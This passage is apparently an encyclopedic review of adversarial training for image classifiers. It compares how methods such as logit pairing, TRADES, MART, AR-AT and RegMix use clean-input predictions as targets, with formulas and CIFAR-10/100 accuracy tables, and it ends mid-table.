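# Clean-input predictions as an extra target in adversarial training: effects on robust and clean accuracy

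## Adversarial training and what a clean target is

Adversarial training means training a classifier on inputs that an attack has altered to cause errors. Most of the research concerns images, where changes to pixel values too slight for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel pictures it otherwise gets right. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports an early demonstration on handwritten digits. Larger changes, up to a quarter of the brightness range, raised a network's error rate to 89.4%. After training partly on altered digits, the same kind of network had an error rate of 17.9%.

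The unaltered image x is the clean input, and the altered image x′ = x + δ is the adversarial example. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to give x′ the correct label. Some methods also train the network to make its output on x′ resemble a clean target, which is a prediction made on x.

### The objective and the attacks

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

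$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here θ is the network's weights, y is the correct class, L is the loss and S is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so the attack has to run again on every batch.

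In most of this literature, S is the ℓ∞ ball, which contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε. The usual ε is 8/255. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks read these values rescaled to between 0 and 1, so one storage step becomes 1/255. A bound of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every colour value by up to eight steps in either direction, about 3% of the range. Most of the numbers below come from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker can adjust 3,072 values.

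The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues makes an adversarial example in one step:

$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

FGSM uses the gradient to find which direction of change in each colour value raises the loss, then moves the value by ε in that direction. Each change is tiny, but the effects of thousands of them add up. In a linear unit with n inputs and average weight size m, they shift the output by εmn, which grows with the size of the image.

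FGSM would be exact if the loss were linear in the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD) allows for curvature by taking shorter steps of size α and recomputing the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y))\big)$$

The projection Π moves any value outside the permitted range back to its edge. A common training recipe, called PGD-10, starts from a random point and takes ten steps of 2/255. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not find perturbations with much higher loss.

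The extra steps make training slower. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained ResNet-18, a small standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with over twenty methods under equal settings. Multi-step PGD training with averaged weights took 7,027 seconds and reached 50.49% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a stringent test described below. A one-step method called NuAT took 2,937 seconds and reached 50.10%. But one-step training risks catastrophic overfitting, in which robust accuracy abruptly collapses to near zero while clean accuracy stays high.

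### Accuracy, overfitting and the trade-off

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a specified attack and perturbation size. The attack must be specified because a weak one makes the model look more robust than it is. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces failures of projected gradient descent (PGD) to its fixed step size and to the loss it maximizes. For example, multiplying all of a network's raw scores by a large constant doesn't change its decisions, but it can make the gradients vanish numerically, so PGD can't use them to find an adversarial example.

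AutoAttack combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and maximize different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified point, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. AutoAttack was run on more than 50 published classifiers and lowered robust accuracy by over ten percentage points on 13 of them. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, still uses AutoAttack as its test.

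Robust generalisation is robust accuracy on test data rather than on training images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reported an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with 100% robust accuracy on its training images and 45.8% on test images. Papers often report the difference between training and test robust accuracy. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026), for instance, measures it under PGD-10 and calls it the robust generalisation gap.

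The gap also widens as training continues. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on adversarial training images kept falling. This robust overfitting develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting and also affects multi-step training. Early stopping avoids much of it, and allowed plain PGD training to match the published robust accuracy of TRADES, a 2019 method that uses the model's own clean output as a target. Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoint by its performance on the test set, which makes the peak look somewhat better than it would in practice. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still lists robust overfitting as a central failure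 mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve.

Clean accuracy can rise during training while robust accuracy falls. In *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (Wu, Wang and Chen, 2023), a ResNet-18 trained with plain adversarial training had 48.81% accuracy under AutoAttack at its best checkpoint and 43.19% at its last, while its clean accuracy rose from 82.52% to 83.77%. A method can therefore seem to trade robustness for clean accuracy merely because its results come from a later checkpoint.

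Clean and robust accuracy trade off even without that complication. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, while the best undefended model has 99.5% clean accuracy. The leaderboard's newest entries date from 2024, and its 98 models average 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.59 points below that of undefended networks with the same or a similar architecture. More than half of these comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one, but the gap is about the same for exact matches alone, at 7.92 points.

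The reason clean accuracy drops is less settled. Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network that fitted every training image, clean and perturbed, so it had the capacity to do both. Its accuracy dropped on new images, and the drop shrank as the training set grew. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop to needlessly complicated decision boundaries. When they varied the perturbation size for training images close to a boundary, clean accuracy changed but robust accuracy hardly did. If they are right, some clean accuracy is lost without any gain in robustness, and a better training target might recover it.

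### Ways to compare two outputs

For K classes, a classifier produces K raw scores z₁, …, z_K, its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

A hard label puts all the probability on the correct class. A soft label q spreads it across classes, for example 0.7 on "cat", 0.25 on "dog" and 0.05 on the others. Soft labels usually come from another prediction, and dividing the logits by a temperature τ above 1 before the softmax makes them softer.

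Cross-entropy, the ordinary classification loss, measures how little probability the model gives to what the label favours:

$$\mathrm{CE}(q,p)=-\sum_i q_i\log p_i$$

With a hard label it reduces to −log p_y. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts the label's own uncertainty, so that it is zero when the two distributions agree:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_i q_i\log\frac{q_i}{p_i}=\mathrm{CE}(q,p)-H(q),\qquad H(q)=-\sum_i q_i\log q_i$$

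If q is constant, H(q) is also constant, so the two losses train the model identically. They train it differently when q comes from a network that the loss also updates.

Squared error on logits skips the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{SE}(z',z)=\sum_i (z'_i-z_i)^2$$

Matching logits with squared error is stricter than matching probabilities with KL divergence, because it also forces the model to copy the overall level of the scores, which doesn't affect the decision. For example, the logits (2, 0) and (5, 3) give identical probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero, but their squared error is 18.

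KL is also asymmetric. With q = (0.9, 0.1) and p = (0.5, 0.5), KL(q‖p) is about 0.37 and KL(p‖q) about 0.51. Papers are inconsistent about the order. *SORA* (2026) prints the KL term of TRADES with the clean output first, while *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* (Zi, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) prints it with the adversarial output first. Part of the confusion may come from the widely used PyTorch library, whose KL function takes the prediction first and the target second, the reverse of the mathematical notation. The printed order is therefore weak evidence of which direction an experiment computed.

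### One loss with three slots

Most of the methods fit, with small changes, into a single loss on the adversarial output f(x′):

$$\mathcal{L}=a\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f(x')\big)+b\,D_1\big(f(x'),f(\tilde{x})\big)+c\,D_2\big(f(x'),t(x)\big)$$

The first term compares f(x′) with the true label. The second compares f(x′) with the output on x̃, another perturbed version of the same image, which may be adversarial or random. The third compares it with the clean target t(x). D₁ and D₂ can be squared error or KL in either direction, and the weights a, b and c set how much each comparison counts.

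Plain adversarial training sets b and c to zero. Several fast methods add the second term as a squared distance between the model's outputs on the finished adversarial example and on the perturbation from which the attack started. *RegMix* (Liu and Ojha, 2025) replaces that distance with two unequally weighted KL terms, one in each direction, and uses the model's own clean output in the third term. Other methods apply the true label to the clean image. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Waseda, Chang and Echizen, 2024) starts from a loss that applies the label to both the clean and adversarial images, whereas TRADES applies it only to the clean image.

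The formula leaves two choices open. The first is which loss the attack maximises to make x′. This is usually cross-entropy with the true label, but TRADES uses the divergence from the clean output. The second is whether to apply a stop-gradient to t(x) when it comes from a network still in training. Without one, minimising the distance between the two outputs can make the clean output worse instead of improving the adversarial one. A stop-gradient prevents this by treating t(x) as a constant.

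### Two meanings of "clean knowledge"

When papers credit a gain to "clean knowledge", the term can refer to predictions that any network makes on clean inputs, or to the predictions of a network trained only on clean inputs. A robust teacher, a frozen network that has itself been through adversarial training, supplies the first without the second when it is queried on clean images. Conversely, a clean-trained network can label perturbed images, though *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (2019) records an early suspicion that such a network would estimate probabilities poorly on them.

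The target depends on whether the network that produces it was trained on clean or adversarial images. Wu and colleagues compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and found that the standard one was confident on both clean and attacked images, while the robust one spread its probability more widely on both. Using a clean-trained network's predictions as targets therefore pushes the robust model towards a confidence that robust models do not normally show. Zi and colleagues conclude that soft labels from clean-trained networks do not improve robustness, but this does not show that predictions on clean inputs are poor targets, since their own method trains a small network on what a robust teacher predicts for clean images.

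A clean target can come from the robust model itself, a guide model trained alongside it, a frozen robust or clean teacher, or a running average of the robust model's weights. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020) tried both a frozen clean teacher and a guide model in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*.

| Source of the clean target | What the source trained on | Behaviour while the robust model trains | Example |
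|---|---|---|---|
| The robust model itself | Adversarial examples, often with clean inputs too | Changes at every step | TRADES |
| Guide model | Clean inputs | Learns at the same time | Cui and colleagues, main method |
| Frozen clean teacher | Clean inputs | Fixed | Cui and colleagues, first version |
| Frozen robust teacher | Adversarial examples, often with clean inputs too | Fixed | Zi and colleagues |
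| Averaged copy | Nothing directly; it averages the robust model's past weights | Trails behind the robust model | Wu and colleagues |

The averaged copy needs no second round of training. After each step, Wu and colleagues update its weights as θ_avg ← γθ_avg + (1 − γ)θ, with γ a decay factor. They query the copy on the clean image, soften its prediction with a temperature that falls over the course of training, and mix the result P_avg(x) with the true label, written as a distribution **y**:

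$$q=\lambda\,P_{\mathrm{avg}}(x)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathbf{y}$$

The share λ grows during training, but it drops for any image that the copy misclassifies, so that the correct class keeps the highest probability. The mixture q replaces the true label in the first term of the loss, so the clean target adds no third term. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the method raised AutoAttack accuracy from 48.81% to 50.38% at the best checkpoint and from 43.19% to 47.18% at the last. Clean accuracy barely changed at the best checkpoint (82.52% without the method, 82.41% with it) and rose by 1.31 points at the last. The larger robust gain at the end of training suggests that much of the benefit comes from slowing robust overfitting.

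## Using the model's own clean output as the target

The robust model itself is the simplest source of a clean target because it requires no second network. But the same weights produce the outputs on both the clean and adversarial inputs, so training these outputs to match can make the clean prediction worse.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks on a mixture of clean and adversarial images and added a squared error between the two sets of logits:

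$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ALP}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f(x)\big)+\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\lVert z-z'\rVert^2$$

Here z and z′ are the logits for x and x′. The true label indicates that both images belong to the same class, but not that x′ is closer to x than to any other image of that class. The pairing term was meant to add this information.

The weight λ sets how much the agreement term counts relative to the labels. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, most weights from 0.5 to 1 helped, while weights above 2 gave roughly the same results as training without the term. At 0.5, accuracy under PGD rose from 44.4% to 46.9% and clean accuracy fell from 96.9% to 96.2%. On MNIST, an easier dataset of handwritten digits, robust accuracy rose from 93.2% to 96.4% and clean accuracy from 98.5% to 98.8%. The largest gain was on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in a thousand classes,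 where robust accuracy rose from 3.9% to 27.9%. However, attacks with more steps later broke that defence.

Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, found a larger drop in clean accuracy. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 using only adversarial images for the label loss. Logit pairing raised accuracy under PGD-20, the twenty-step attack, from 45.3% to 48.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 75.8% to 74.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, robust accuracy rose by 2.3 points and clean accuracy fell by 5.3 points, from 50.2% to 44.9%. They used a pairing weight ten times larger on CIFAR-100, which may explain part of the difference.

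Even the gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 may be smaller than the gain measured with PGD. Under SPSA, an attack that doesn't use the network's gradients, logit pairing scored 46.1% and plain adversarial training scored 45.4%. Summers and Dinneen ran SPSA on only 1,000 images, which is too few to show whether such a small difference is real.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting a model's errors under attack into two groups. Some images are wrong even without a perturbation. Others are right when clean but lie so close to a decision boundary that a perturbation within the bound can push them across. Their method, TRADES, has one loss term for each group:

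$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{TRADES}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f(x)\big)+\beta\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$$

p is the model's probability distribution on the clean image x, and q is its distribution on the adversarial image x′. The cross-entropy term trains the network to classify clean images. The KL term makes the prediction stable around each image, which pushes the decision boundary away from the image.

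Unlike logit pairing, TRADES never compares the output on x′ with the true label. The network learns about the correct class of x′ only through its own prediction on x. The KL term therefore also works on unlabelled images. Zhang and colleagues add that this term can take the two outputs in either order, so both orders used in later papers are compatible with the original method.

The attack maximises the same KL term, but at x′ = x both the divergence and its gradient are zero, so PGD has no direction to move in. TRADES therefore adds a little random noise to x before the first step. Waseda and colleagues measured 0.184 seconds per batch for TRADES, against 0.122 for plain adversarial training, and attribute the extra time to the KL attack, which needs the clean output as well as the adversarial one.

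The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, controls the trade-off directly. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several settings and tested it with PGD-20:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

As β grows, robust accuracy rises less for each point of clean accuracy lost. Raising β from 1 to 2 lowers clean accuracy by 1.8 points and raises robust accuracy by 3.5 points, while raising it from 4 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 1.2 points and raises robust accuracy by only 0.4. The tradeoff also depends on the dataset. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 improved robust accuracy by 4.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points.

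With WideResNet-34-10, a much larger network, β = 6 gave 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues compared this with 87.30% and 47.04% for the plain adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. That comparison overstates TRADES's advantage in robustness, since early stopping later brought plain adversarial training up to about the same robust accuracy. *SORA* still used β = 6 for its CIFAR-10 experiments in 2026. Liu and Ojha's RegMix also keeps the model's own clean output as a target and adds an adversarial target alongside it.

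A toy example by Zhang and colleagues shows what the KL term does when nothing balances it. Inputs lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates between positive and negative in stripes of width ε. A classifier that gets every clean input right is vulnerable everywhere, because every point is within ε of a stripe with the other label. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, but no perturbation can change its prediction. The TRADES solution tends towards the accurate classifier as β approaches zero, and towards the constant one as β grows without limit. A constant output would also minimise the KL term on real images, and only the label term prevents the network from learning one.

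### MART

TRADES pulls the clean and adversarial outputs together even when the clean prediction is wrong, as *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024) points out. The target for x′ then favours the wrong class. MART, introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2020), treats misclassified images separately.

MART grew out of an experiment on CIFAR-10. Wang, Zou and colleagues trained a small network and collected the 13% of training images that it misclassified without any perturbation, plus an equal number that it classified correctly. They then retrained the network, changing the treatment of one group at a time. Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed lowered robust accuracy drastically, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed had only a slight effect. Adding a KL term for either group raised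 robust accuracy, with a larger gain for the misclassified images.

MART therefore weights the KL term by how little probability the model gives to the correct class on the clean image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MART}}=\mathrm{BCE}(q,y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\,(1-p_y)$$

$$\mathrm{BCE}(q,y)=-\log q_y-\log\Big(1-\max_{k\neq y}q_k\Big)$$

BCE (boosted cross-entropy) is the usual cross-entropy on the adversarial image plus a penalty on the most probable wrong class. The KL term has a weight of 0.1λ if the model gives the correct class a probability of 90% on the clean image, and 0.8λ if it gives 20%.

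The loss applies the clean target most strongly where it is least accurate. The reasoning is that an image the network can't classify even when clean may be too hard to learn under attack, but the network can still learn to keep its output stable. The network also trains on x′ with the true label through BCE, so it doesn't depend on the clean prediction to learn the correct class.

The results don't clearly favour MART or TRADES. Waseda and colleagues reran both on ResNet-18. On CIFAR-10, MART had higher clean accuracy (82.15% against 81.25%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack (47.83% against 48.54%). On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was almost equal (54.54% for MART and 54.74% for TRADES), but MART had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (26.04% against 23.60%).

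### How agreement can cost clean accuracy

If D is any of these distances, the chain rule splits its gradient into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta D\big(f(x'),f(x)\big)=\nabla_\theta D\big(f(x'),\mathrm{sg}[f(x)]\big)+\nabla_\theta D\big(\mathrm{sg}[f(x')],f(x)\big)$$

The symbol sg marks a stop-gradient on the output in brackets. Holding f(x) constant makes training move the adversarial output towards the clean one, and holding f(x′) constant does the reverse. *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) writes the gradient of TRADES in this form. Waseda and colleagues use a similar split with a factor of one half, which gives the right value for the distance but half the gradient. Because the gradient is the full sum of the two terms, a stop-gradient on f(x) removes the movement of the clean output without weakening the movement of the adversarial one.

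Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on a clean image and q = (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on its adversarial version, and the first class is correct. The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is about 0.37. Its gradient on the adversarial logits is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_i}=q_i-p_i=(-0.4,\ 0.4,\ 0)$$

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises the adversarial score of the correct class and lowers that of the second class, as it should. Without a stop-gradient, the clean logits receive a gradient too:

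$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_i}=p_i\Big(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\Big)\approx(0.33,\ -0.29,\ -0.04)$$

Here a descent step lowers the clean score of the correct class and raises the score of the wrong class that the attack promoted.

The label term in TRADES opposes the KL term, with a gradient of (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean logits. With β = 1, the two terms' gradients on the correct class nearly cancel, leaving 0.03. With the usual β = 6, the KL term contributes 1.99 and the label term −0.30, so together they lower the correct class's score.

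The push is weaker in MART. The factor 1 − p_y reduces the KL gradient to 0.3 of its size. The factor also shrinks as p_y rises, so its own gradient pushes towards the correct class. At λ = 1, these two effects leave a push of only about 0.02 on the correct class.

These figures treat the two outputs separately, but both depend on the same weights. A weight change that raises the correct class's probability on x′ will often raise it on x as well, and that increase may outweigh the damage. The example shows how clean accuracy can fall, but not how far it will fall in a trained network.

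Logit pairing has the same mechanism in a simpler form. When the pairing term is a squared error, its gradients on the clean and adversarial logits are equal and opposite. Summers and Dinneen argue that the gradient on the clean logits is the one that matters, because cross-entropy already pushes the adversarial logits in the right direction, much more strongly than the pairing term does. The main effect pairing adds is to lower the network's confidence on clean images.

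Their measurements support this. Pairing cut the variance of the logits on clean test images from 8.31 to 4.02. When they dropped the pairing term and penalised large logits directly, they recovered slightly more than half of pairing's gain in robustness. Using both together made the results worse than pairing alone. Kannan and colleagues had found that pairing the logits of randomly chosen clean images, usually from different classes, also produced high robustness on MNIST and SVHN, although an unrelated image gives no information about the correct output for x′.

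Part of the benefit of logit pairing comes from lower confidence and has little to do with the content of the clean prediction. Summers and Dinneen separated the two effects by using cross-entropy to compare the outputs and a separate penalty to keep the logits small. This improved accuracy under PGD-10 by 1.9 points over ordinary logit pairing. Combined with softened labels and blended training images, their method reached 51.0% accuracy under PGD-20, but clean accuracy dropped to 68.5%.

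Not everyone treats the gradient on the clean side as something to remove. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* (2023) shows that training with KL divergence is equivalent to training with a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy with soft labels. In KL(p‖q), the cross-entropy part trains the adversarial output. The squared-error part trains the clean output, by comparing the gaps between class scores:

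$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_i}=\sum_j p_ip_j\big[(z_i-z_j)-(z'_i-z'_j)\big]$$

The squared-error part of the loss has no effect if the clean output has a stop-gradient or is replaced by a frozen teacher's output. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* treats this as discarding useful information and changes the training so that the squared error always has an effect. The two views are compatible if the squared error trains the adversarial output, because the harm in the example comes from changing the clean output.

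### Stop-gradients and separate normalisation

Waseda and colleagues tested in 2024 whether removing the gradient on the clean side helps in practice. Most of their experiments compare internal representations, the activations inside a network from which its last layer computes the logits. Their evidence therefore bears only indirectly on methods that compare output probabilities. They began with a loss that applies the true label to both images:

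$$\mathcal{L}=a\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f(x')\big)+a'\,\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f(x)\big)+c\,\mathrm{Dist}(h',h)$$

Here h and h′ are the internal representations of x and x′, and Dist is the cosine distance, which depends on the angle between h and h′. The weights a, a′ and c set how much each term counts.

During training, the gradient of the two label terms conflicted with the gradient of the distance term for over 40% of the network's parameters, and the average similarity between the two gradients stayed near zero. Gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, which means that a small step to reduce one loss increases the other. In a further test, the share was around 50% at every batch size, so the conflict was not just noise from small batches.

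Gradient conflict on 40% or 50% of the parameters is weak evidence by itself, because two unrelated gradients would also conflict on about half of them. A second experiment by Waseda and colleagues is more informative. The conflict was strong when they trained with only the part of the loss that moves the clean representation towards the adversarial one, but it largely disappeared when they used only the part that moves the adversarial representation towards the clean one.

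Waseda and colleagues also identified a problem with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using their mean and variance over the current batch and stores running averages of both for use at test time. Clean and adversarial images produce different activations, so if they share normalisation layers, the stored averages combine the two groups and fit neither well. They gave the clean images their own normalisation layers during training and shared all the other weights. At test time, every image goes through the normalisation layers trained on adversarial images, so the method doesn't require knowing which images an attacker has altered.

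The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent:

| Stop-gradient | Separate normalisation | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82.93 / 46.50 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 61.70 / 20.72 |
| Yes | No | 82.47 / 45.21 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 61.82 / 19.76 |
| No | Yes | 84.35 / 47.96 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 62.72 / 24.32 |
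| Yes | Yes | 85.51 / 49.30 | 88.27 / 47.98 | 67.04 / 22.25 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

A stop-gradient alone helped little. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it raised the similarity between the gradients from 0.06 to 0.68, but both clean and robust accuracy fell. Separate normalisation raised both accuracies in all four settings, although gradient similarity stayed close to zero in three of them. Reducing the conflict between the gradients therefore doesn't reliably improve the model.

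With separate normalisation for clean and adversarial inputs, adding the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy every time, by about 1.1 points on CIFAR-10 and about 5 on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.3 points. Waseda and colleagues explain the interaction between the stop-gradient and normalisation by the distance between clean and adversarial representations. The stop-gradient removes one of the gradients that pull these representations together, so they end up further apart, and shared normalisation layers then fit them even less well.

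The finished method, AR-AT, also includes a small network that predicts h from h′ before the comparison. In the main ablation, adding this network raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.51% to 87.23% and left AutoAttack accuracy at 49.30%. An appendix lists 86.29% clean accuracy for what appears to be the same configuration, so differences of a point or less in these ablations deserve caution. AR-AT also compares representations at several layers and adjusts the weights of the two label terms during training.

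| Setting | TRADES | AR-AT | AR-AT with averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.25 / 48.54 | 87.82 / 49.02 | 86.44 / 50.28 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 84.33 / 51.75 | 90.89 / 50.77 | 90.06 / 54.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.74 / 23.60 | 67.51 / 23.38 | 67.17 / 24.36 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 57.61 / 26.88 | 72.51 / 24.18 | 72.37 / 27.31 |

AR-AT's clean accuracy was 6 to 15 points higher than that of TRADES. Without weight averaging, its robust accuracy was higher in only one of the four settings, by half a point. With weight averaging, its robust accuracy was higher in all four, but the TRADES models were not weight-averaged.

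During training, AR-AT's clean target comes from the network with its clean normalisation layers. This configuration is an accurate classifier with almost no robustness, even though it shares most of its weights with the robust model. Waseda and colleagues tested both configurations of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. With the adversarial normalisation layers, it had 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% accuracy under PGD-20. When they switched to the clean normalisation layers and left every other weight unchanged, the figures became 92.84% and 1.98%.

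AR-AT assumes that a robust network should represent x and x′ alike. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang and colleagues disagree, arguing that robustness requires the predicted label to stay the same but the internal representation to change with the perturbation. Their training term still uses the model's clean output. It blends the adversarial examples from two augmented versions of an image, such as different crops, and compares the model's prediction on the blend with its two clean predictions, blended in the same proportions.

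Some of Waseda and colleagues' measurements fit this alternative view. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial representations was 0.9985 for their starting loss, 0.9693 for TRADES, 0.9450 for AR-AT, and 0.9423 for plain adversarial training. AR-AT had the best combination of clean and robust accuracy, although its clean and adversarial representations were less similar than those of the starting loss and TRADES.

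### The same changes applied to TRADES

In an appendix, Waseda and colleagues carried the idea over to output probabilities. They found conflicting gradients in many layers of a TRADES model, then built an asymmetric version with a stop-gradient on the clean output and separate normalisation. These are the results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack accuracy (%) |
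|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 |
| Asymmetric TRADES | 85.62 | 48.58 |
| Asymmetric TRADES without the stop-gradient | 82.13 | 48.97 |
| Asymmetric TRADES without separate normalisation | 80.90 | 49.93 |

Clean accuracy rose by 4.4 points and robust accuracy by only 0.04, though Waseda and colleagues describe the result as an improvement in both. Most of the gain in clean accuracy disappeared when either change was missing.

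The asymmetric version also applies the true label to the adversarial image, which TRADES never does, and its printed formula reverses the arguments of the KL divergence. The reversal makes little difference in the three-class example, where the gradient on the adversarial logits becomes about (−0.38, 0.42, −0.04) instead of (−0.4, 0.4, 0). The extra label could matter more. Comparing the asymmetric version with and without the stop-gradient therefore gives a fairer estimate of the stop-gradient's effect, since both include the extra label. In that comparison, the stop-gradient raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.4 points. The table gives no spread across repeated runs, so the small drop in robust accuracy may be noise.

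Asymmetric TRADES also came close to the method of Cui and colleagues, which takes its clean target from a guide model and scored 85.50% clean and 49.26% under AutoAttack in the same comparison. Waseda and colleagues suggest that a guide model helps because it keeps the clean and adversarial gradients and normalisation statistics separate, and they tested this by varying how many layers the clean and adversarial branches shared. With fully shared weights, it was hard to reach high robust accuracy using either the starting loss or the version of AR-AT without separate normalisation. Both did better with two separate networks. The version with separate normalisation did not need a second network and performed better when the branches shared layers.

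## Adding a clean target beside an adversarial one: the RegMix experiments

Besides using the clean prediction as a target, TRADES changes the attack and applies the true label to a different image, so comparing it with plain adversarial training can't isolate the effect of the clean prediction. RegMix, which Liu and Ojha released in October 2025, allows a closer comparison. One version pulls the adversarial output towards the output on another perturbed copy of the same image. The other keeps that target and adds the model's own clean output as a second one.

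### FGSM-PGI and FGSM-PGK

RegMix builds on two fast methods that make each adversarial example with a single gradient step. Such methods risk catastrophic overfitting, which *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) links to the quality of the training examples. On CIFAR-10, one-step training collapsed at about epoch 20 when it started from the clean image and at about epoch 74 when it started from a random perturbation. Each collapse coincided with a sharp drop in the share of adversarial examples that fooled the network. Training with two-step PGD did not collapse in 110 epochs. Its first step gives the second an adversarial starting point but requires an extra gradient computation.

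Their method, FGSM-PGI, gets an adversarial starting point for free by reusing perturbations from earlier in training. The best version stores two things for every training image, a starting perturbation η and a running sum m of past gradient signs:

$$g=\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta_t,y)\big),\qquad \delta=\Pi(\eta_t+s\,g)$$

$$m_{t+1}=\mu\,m_t+g,\qquad \eta_{t+1}=\Pi\big(\eta_t+s\,\mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})\big)$$

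Here t counts epochs, s is the step size, and μ = 0.3 makes old gradients fade. The perturbation δ produces the adversarial example x′ = x + δ for the current epoch, and η for the next epoch comes from the running sum. The loss applies the true label to x′ and penalises the squared distance between the outputs on the final and the initial perturbation:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{PGI}}=\mathrm{CE}\big(y,f(x')\big)+\lambda\,\lVert f(x')-f(x+\eta_t)\rVert^2$$

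The clean output appears nowhere in this loss. Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without the penalty, using four kinds of starting perturbation. The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint, in per cent:

| Starting perturbation | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
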